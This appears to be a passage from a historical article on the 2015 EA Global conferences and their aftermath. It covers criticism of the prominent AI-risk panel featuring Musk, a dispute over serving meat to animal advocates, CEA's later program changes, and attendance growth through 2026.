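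Matthews returned to the subject after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. As quoted in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, he blamed the movement's culture, which he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than "longtermism per se", the view that the long-term future should be a main concern of people trying to do good. This continued his 2015 complaint about a closed group of like-minded people, but put much less weight on the cause they had chosen. He did not take back his argument about tiny probabilities there.

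### How central the panel was

Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). By contrast, Labenz, who ran the 2016 conference, wrote in CEA's *Review of EA Global 2016* (2016) that Musk had taken part in "an AI side event". But Labenz also conceded that the team had featured Musk prominently in some of its marketing, and that people therefore saw him as the face of EA Global 2015. In Labenz's view, this contributed heavily to the impression that the conference was about technology and AI risk, an impression the organizers had not intended to give.

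The admission about marketing is the more credible part of this account, since CEA had no reason to invent it. A MIRI newsletter sent before applications closed in June also supports it, naming Elon Musk as the keynote speaker.

The description of the panel as a "side event" is harder to accept. The big-tent article mentioned that participants would have heard Jacqueline Fuller's featured presentation just before the panel, which suggests that the panel was prominent in the main program. Hutchinson and the co-author mentioned her talk to show that the conference had not neglected poverty, so they were not trying to make the panel look important. Kaufman also listed the panel among the ordinary sessions.

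The rest of the program supports the organizers better, since only one of the 31 sessions in Kaufman's index was explicitly about AI. Matthews was right about the publicity, but an attendee who skipped the panel could have spent most of the weekend on other subjects. But Labenz reported that members of the movement had also told CEA that its earlier events were "too focused on specific causes".

His larger claim was about the movement's direction, which several of the replies missed. A response printed in Philanthropy Daily (2015) with an extract from his article said that the money moving through GiveWell and Giving What We Can went overwhelmingly to global poverty. The 2014 survey had also found more support for poverty than for the far future. Both facts describe the movement at the time, and its interest could still have been shifting elsewhere while most of its money went to poverty.

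The funding figures partly support the idea of a shift. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published the same month as the conference, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk's $10 million gift equaled about five years of their combined spending. AI safety was still a very small field, but it was growing quickly, and Musk, who appeared in the conference's publicity, was responsible for much of that growth.

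## Animal advocates' complaints and what later conferences changed

Matthews thought the Mountain View conference had neglected the global poor. Animal advocates had other complaints, the loudest about the food. The organizers had told them the conference would be entirely vegan, but shortly before it opened, the advocates learned that it would serve some animal products, including meat. Kaufman wrote in *Meat at EA Global* (2015) that they found out a few days beforehand, while a commenter on the EA Forum remembered the promise standing until the day before.

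According to Kaufman, the ordinary food lines had mostly vegan dishes and no meat, and anyone who really wanted meat could get it from a separate area. The dispute was therefore less about what vegans could eat than about what an effective altruism conference should offer. The dispute was confined to Mountain View. Oxford served only snacks, and one Melbourne attendee remembers carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus.

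### The argument over serving meat

Kaufman quoted at length from a post by Kelsey, who wrote the blog The Unit of Caring and thought EA events should not serve meat. Kelsey relied on three principles, including "secularism" and "anti-outrage." "Secularism" meant respecting the preferences of people you disagree with, so that people can work in the same room despite profound disagreements. "Anti-outrage" meant that the angriest group should not win automatically, that organizers need another way to judge how much people care, and that even a strong preference can lose.

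The third principle, "official sanction", mattered most here. Kelsey distinguished between leaving people free to do what they think is right and having the event approve of it. As a deliberately absurd comparison, Kelsey imagined a conference that opened with an optional session of calling the police on homeless people, limited to two particularly smelly ones. Making the session optional and small would not reassure anyone who objected to it. Kelsey's compromise was that people could keep eating meat but should not ask EA Global to approve of it or pay for it.

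Kaufman accepted the principles and argued that the organizers had met them. He imagined effective altruists holding their annual conference in 1915, with some campaigning to ban alcohol and others believing that it made life better on balance. The organizers could serve alcohol as usual, serve it only in a separate area, serve none but let people bring their own, or ban it. Kaufman preferred the separate area, because it made the campaigners' preference the default without implying that effective altruism had settled the question. He does not drink and sympathizes strongly with the temperance movement, so he did not mean the comparison as mockery.

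The analogy works well for respect but badly for money, because a conference that serves alcohol in a separate area is still buying it, which is what Kelsey objected to. Kelsey's compromise corresponds to Kaufman's third option, where people bring their own. Kaufman was unhappy about his money paying for alcohol, and he acknowledged that animal activists and the temperance activists of a century ago felt much more strongly than he did about funding and official support. Animal activists also believe that every serving of meat has a victim, and few temperance campaigners would have said that about every glass of wine.

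By the movement's own estimates, serving meat did very little direct harm. In a later forum discussion about whether all EA events should be vegetarian, participants used Animal Charity Evaluators' figures to calculate that donating about two cents would offset one meat meal. At that rate, $8 would have offset a meat meal for each of the roughly 400 people in Mountain View. One participant thought the figures might well be much too optimistic and suggested $1 per meal, which would have brought the total to $400.

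Offsets did not satisfy the advocate who had started the discussion, because direct harm was not the main complaint. The advocate wrote that seeing people eat animals at an EA event felt like seeing them cut up malaria nets that a charity was about to hand out. The participant who proposed the $1 donation agreed with the advocate about large conferences, where the organizers buy everyone's food together and the menu has its greatest symbolic effect. The two disagreed mainly about small dinners and restaurant meals.

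### The claim that Musk was responsible

The organizers do not seem to have explained publicly why they changed the menu. An activist who writes the Simple Heart blog said in *Elon Got Me Banned From Effective Altruism. Now I'm Back* (2025) that unnamed insiders had told the writer and other activists that the organizers did it at Elon Musk's request.

This claim is second-hand and anonymous, and the writer had a grievance against the organizers. The organizers did have a plausible motive, since they had put Musk at the center of their publicity and had good reason to keep him happy. But caterers and venues also cause late changes, and Kaufman offered no explanation beyond the difficulty of running a large conference. Without an account from an organizer or Musk, the claim remains unconfirmed.

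The writer also claims that the affair led the organizers to refuse the writer entry to the conference, that year and for years afterwards. After the change, the writer had suggested in an EA Facebook group that a public fight with Musk over eating animals would make "a great story line". Sam Bankman-Fried was among those who replied that "yelling" at Musk would backfire. Others called the idea disastrous because Musk was so valuable to the movement.

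The story suggests that this happened because the activist had publicly proposed protesting at the event, although the title blames Musk. Most organizers would hesitate to admit someone who had done that. Labenz wrote a year later that CEA tried to screen out applicants with "histories of disruptive behavior", but that described admissions in 2016. The activist now thinks it would have been sensible to approach the organizers privately first.

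### The clash of dates and the weak program

The National Animal Rights Conference ran from July 30 to August 2 at a hotel in Alexandria, Virginia, according to IPPL (2015), a primate protection charity. The Farm Animal Rights Movement organized it and billed it as the world's largest and longest-running animal rights gathering, dating back to 1981. It overlapped with all three days of EA Global, which was across the country.

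At least one speaker, Nick Cooney, was on both programs. *Save the Date! National Animal Rights Conference This Summer* (Von Alt, 2015) listed him among the presenters in Virginia, and he also spoke in the animal session in Mountain View. Other advocates presumably had to choose one conference. It is unclear which organizers chose their dates first, but a reader warned EA Global about the clash when it announced its dates.

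In *Mistakes we've made*, its public list of errors, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later conceded that it had not provided strong content on animal advocacy in either 2015 or 2016. It attributed this to organizers who were not active in animal advocacy and had not sought enough advice on speakers and topics. It said some advocates had felt "unvalued" as a result. CEA did not mention the menu or the clash of dates there, though the clash must have made good speakers harder to get in 2015.

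In 2017, CEA hired a consultant from the animal advocacy field. Since 2018, it has taken advice on the program from a panel of experts in different cause areas, which it believes has improved the balance. CEA's Angelina Li wanted more animal welfare content at the 2022 London conference and put together a panel on aquatic animals. Rob Wiblin then interviewed the Shrimp Welfare Project, one of the groups on the panel, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the group began to attract much more attention.

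Expert advisers may have fixed the problem at the conference, but CEA evidently had a wider habit of presenting its staff's priorities as the movement's. Its 2018 edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook* gave far more space to AI than to any other cause and said little about why many members put global health or animals first. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website left out global poverty, which was the members' most popular cause at the time.

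### The 2016 conference

The next EA Global took place at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Just over 1,000 of the 2,152 applicants attended, and there were about 80 speakers. If the usual figures for 2015 are right, it was larger than that year's three conferences combined.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had to push hard to fill the conference, because it had committed to a large event and then problems with its email system kept ticket sales low. CEA now describes some of the messages it sent to sell the remaining places as dishonest. Some gave fake deadlines, and others were sent in the names of people who had not checked the contents. The attendance figure is therefore a poor measure of how much demand had grown since 2015.

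The conference cost $250,000, or about $250 per attendee, not counting staff time and travel. CEA expected tickets and sponsorship to cover all but $20,000 of this. Food was the largest budget item, at about $100 per person.

Labenz attributed some of the changes in 2016, including the choice of venue, directly to experience in Mountain View. Google's campus had been "sprawling", and a more compact layout was one of the main reasons for choosing Berkeley. The team also worked on signs, room layouts, volunteer training and better estimates of how much food to order, in response to feedback on earlier EA Global events.

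Another change was more caution about famous speakers, after the impression Musk's publicity had created. The team no longer made big names a priority but did not rule them out. Several well-known people were interested in speaking in 2016 but had scheduling conflicts, so the lack of a celebrity was partly luck. Labenz thought that with more time and more careful presentation, CEA could invite such people without letting them define the event.

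The third was diversity among speakers. CEA made specific efforts to invite people from underrepresented groups and made sure no panel was all male. The 2015 superintelligence panel, with four male panelists and a male moderator, would not have met that standard. Labenz reported significant improvements in the process since 2015 but was not satisfied with the results.

It is less certain that the complaints changed the menu. CEA served only vegetarian and vegan food in 2016, but Labenz explained the decision without mentioning the dispute in Mountain View. The staff had discussed the menu among themselves and on Facebook. They recognized that many members did not think changing one's diet was an effective way to reduce suffering, and that many others saw a meatless menu as a basic gesture of respect. They printed a restaurant guide in the program for anyone who wanted something else.

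This is very close to Kelsey's compromise. The conference bought no meat, but attendees could go out and buy their own. Given the timing, the previous year's argument almost certainly influenced the decision, though Labenz did not say so. In the survey afterwards, attendees gave mixed answers about the lack of meat but were fairly positive about the food overall. Advocates got the menu change a year before CEA did anything about the program, and CEA still considers the 2016 program weak.

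Labenz attributed other changes to the aims and practical needs of the 2016 conference rather than to problems at the Google event. CEA added a research meeting with academic posters and short talks, and it scheduled long breaks so that people could meet. It chose August because students could travel and suppliers charged less.

### How the series has grown

CEA marked the tenth anniversary of EA Global in August 2025. It had run 24 of the conferences by then, and reported more than 18,000 attendees, an average satisfaction rating of 8.6 out of 10 and over 155,000 "meaningful connections". These figures begin in 2018, so they leave out the conferences from 2015 through 2017.

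Engagement with most of CEA's programs declined moderately in 2023 and 2024 before recovering, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). EA Global had 2,294 different attendees in 2024 and 2,943 in 2025, an increase of 28%. CEA said it had not lowered its admission standards, and attributed much of the increase to sending more emails and moving its East Coast conference to New York. The 2025 London conference drew almost 1,600 people, making it the largest EA event up to that time, according to *Celebrating wins*. An online event, EA Connect, later drew 2,630.

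The smaller, locally organized EAGx conferences began on April 30, 2016, with simultaneous events in Boston and Berkeley. There had been 67 by their tenth anniversary, according to *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026). Australia, which had a small conference in Melbourne in 2015, has hosted eight EAGx conferences. EAGx attendance rose from 2,866 in 2024 to 3,238 in 2025. Li and colleagues list this as 20% growth, but the totals imply 13%.

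In 2024, CEA also revived the name "EA Summit" for a new kind of introductory event. The new events have little in common with the Summits that EA Global replaced. Eighteen had taken place by April 2026, and together with the EAGx conferences they had drawn more than 24,500 attendees in 20 countries.

CEA aimed for 10 to 15% growth across its programs in 2026, deliberately less than it had achieved the year before. In May, Solar (2026) reported in *David Solar's quick takes* that the London conference had received more applications than in 2025, and expected it to be the biggest EA Global yet. CEA scheduled another conference in New York for October, and Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences* lists San Francisco and London for spring 2027.

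The Simple Heart activist, whom CEA admitted again in 2025, found that the London and New York conferences served only vegan food and that there was hardly any debate about it anymore. In *Elon Got Me Banned From Effective Altruism. Now I'm Back*, the activist also judged that animal advocacy, which had felt like an afterthought in 2015, had become the movement's second priority, just below AI safety. This is one person's impression, but the activist has little reason to flatter CEA. It also suggests that animal advocacy rose in priority without AI safety falling.

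### What the 2015 conference itself achieved

There is much less evidence about the effects of the 2015 conference than about those of later ones. For 2016, Labenz reported that 14% of the about 90 people who answered a follow-up survey, or about 13 people, had significantly changed their life plans. CEA also counted 23 attendees who signed Giving What We Can's pledge at the conference or in the weeks after it. Labenz acknowledged that people influenced by the conference were probably more likely to answer the survey. Nobody seems to have published even this much evidence for 2015.

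Later in 2015, someone asked on the EA Forum whether anyone had evaluated the conference. A person with friends at Charity Science replied that probably nobody had, but that the charity had made at least one new hire through EA Global. This person thought the charity had probably found extra funding there too, because it had since taken on two other permanent staff. The claim about the hire is more reliable than the one about funding, since the money could have come from elsewhere.

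The same commenter judged the conference good on balance but disappointing for its size. The commenter thought the movement had gone back to normal after a burst of good and bad attention, and had seen no lasting damage to AI safety's reputation from Matthews's article. Some animal advocates felt snubbed, though, and a few of the newer ones were rumored to have left the movement.

One person who arrived in Melbourne knowing nobody looked at the conference photograph ten years later and saw many people who had since become colleagues and close friends. The Simple Heart activist stopped organizing effective altruism meetups in the Bay Area after the conference organizers' refusal.
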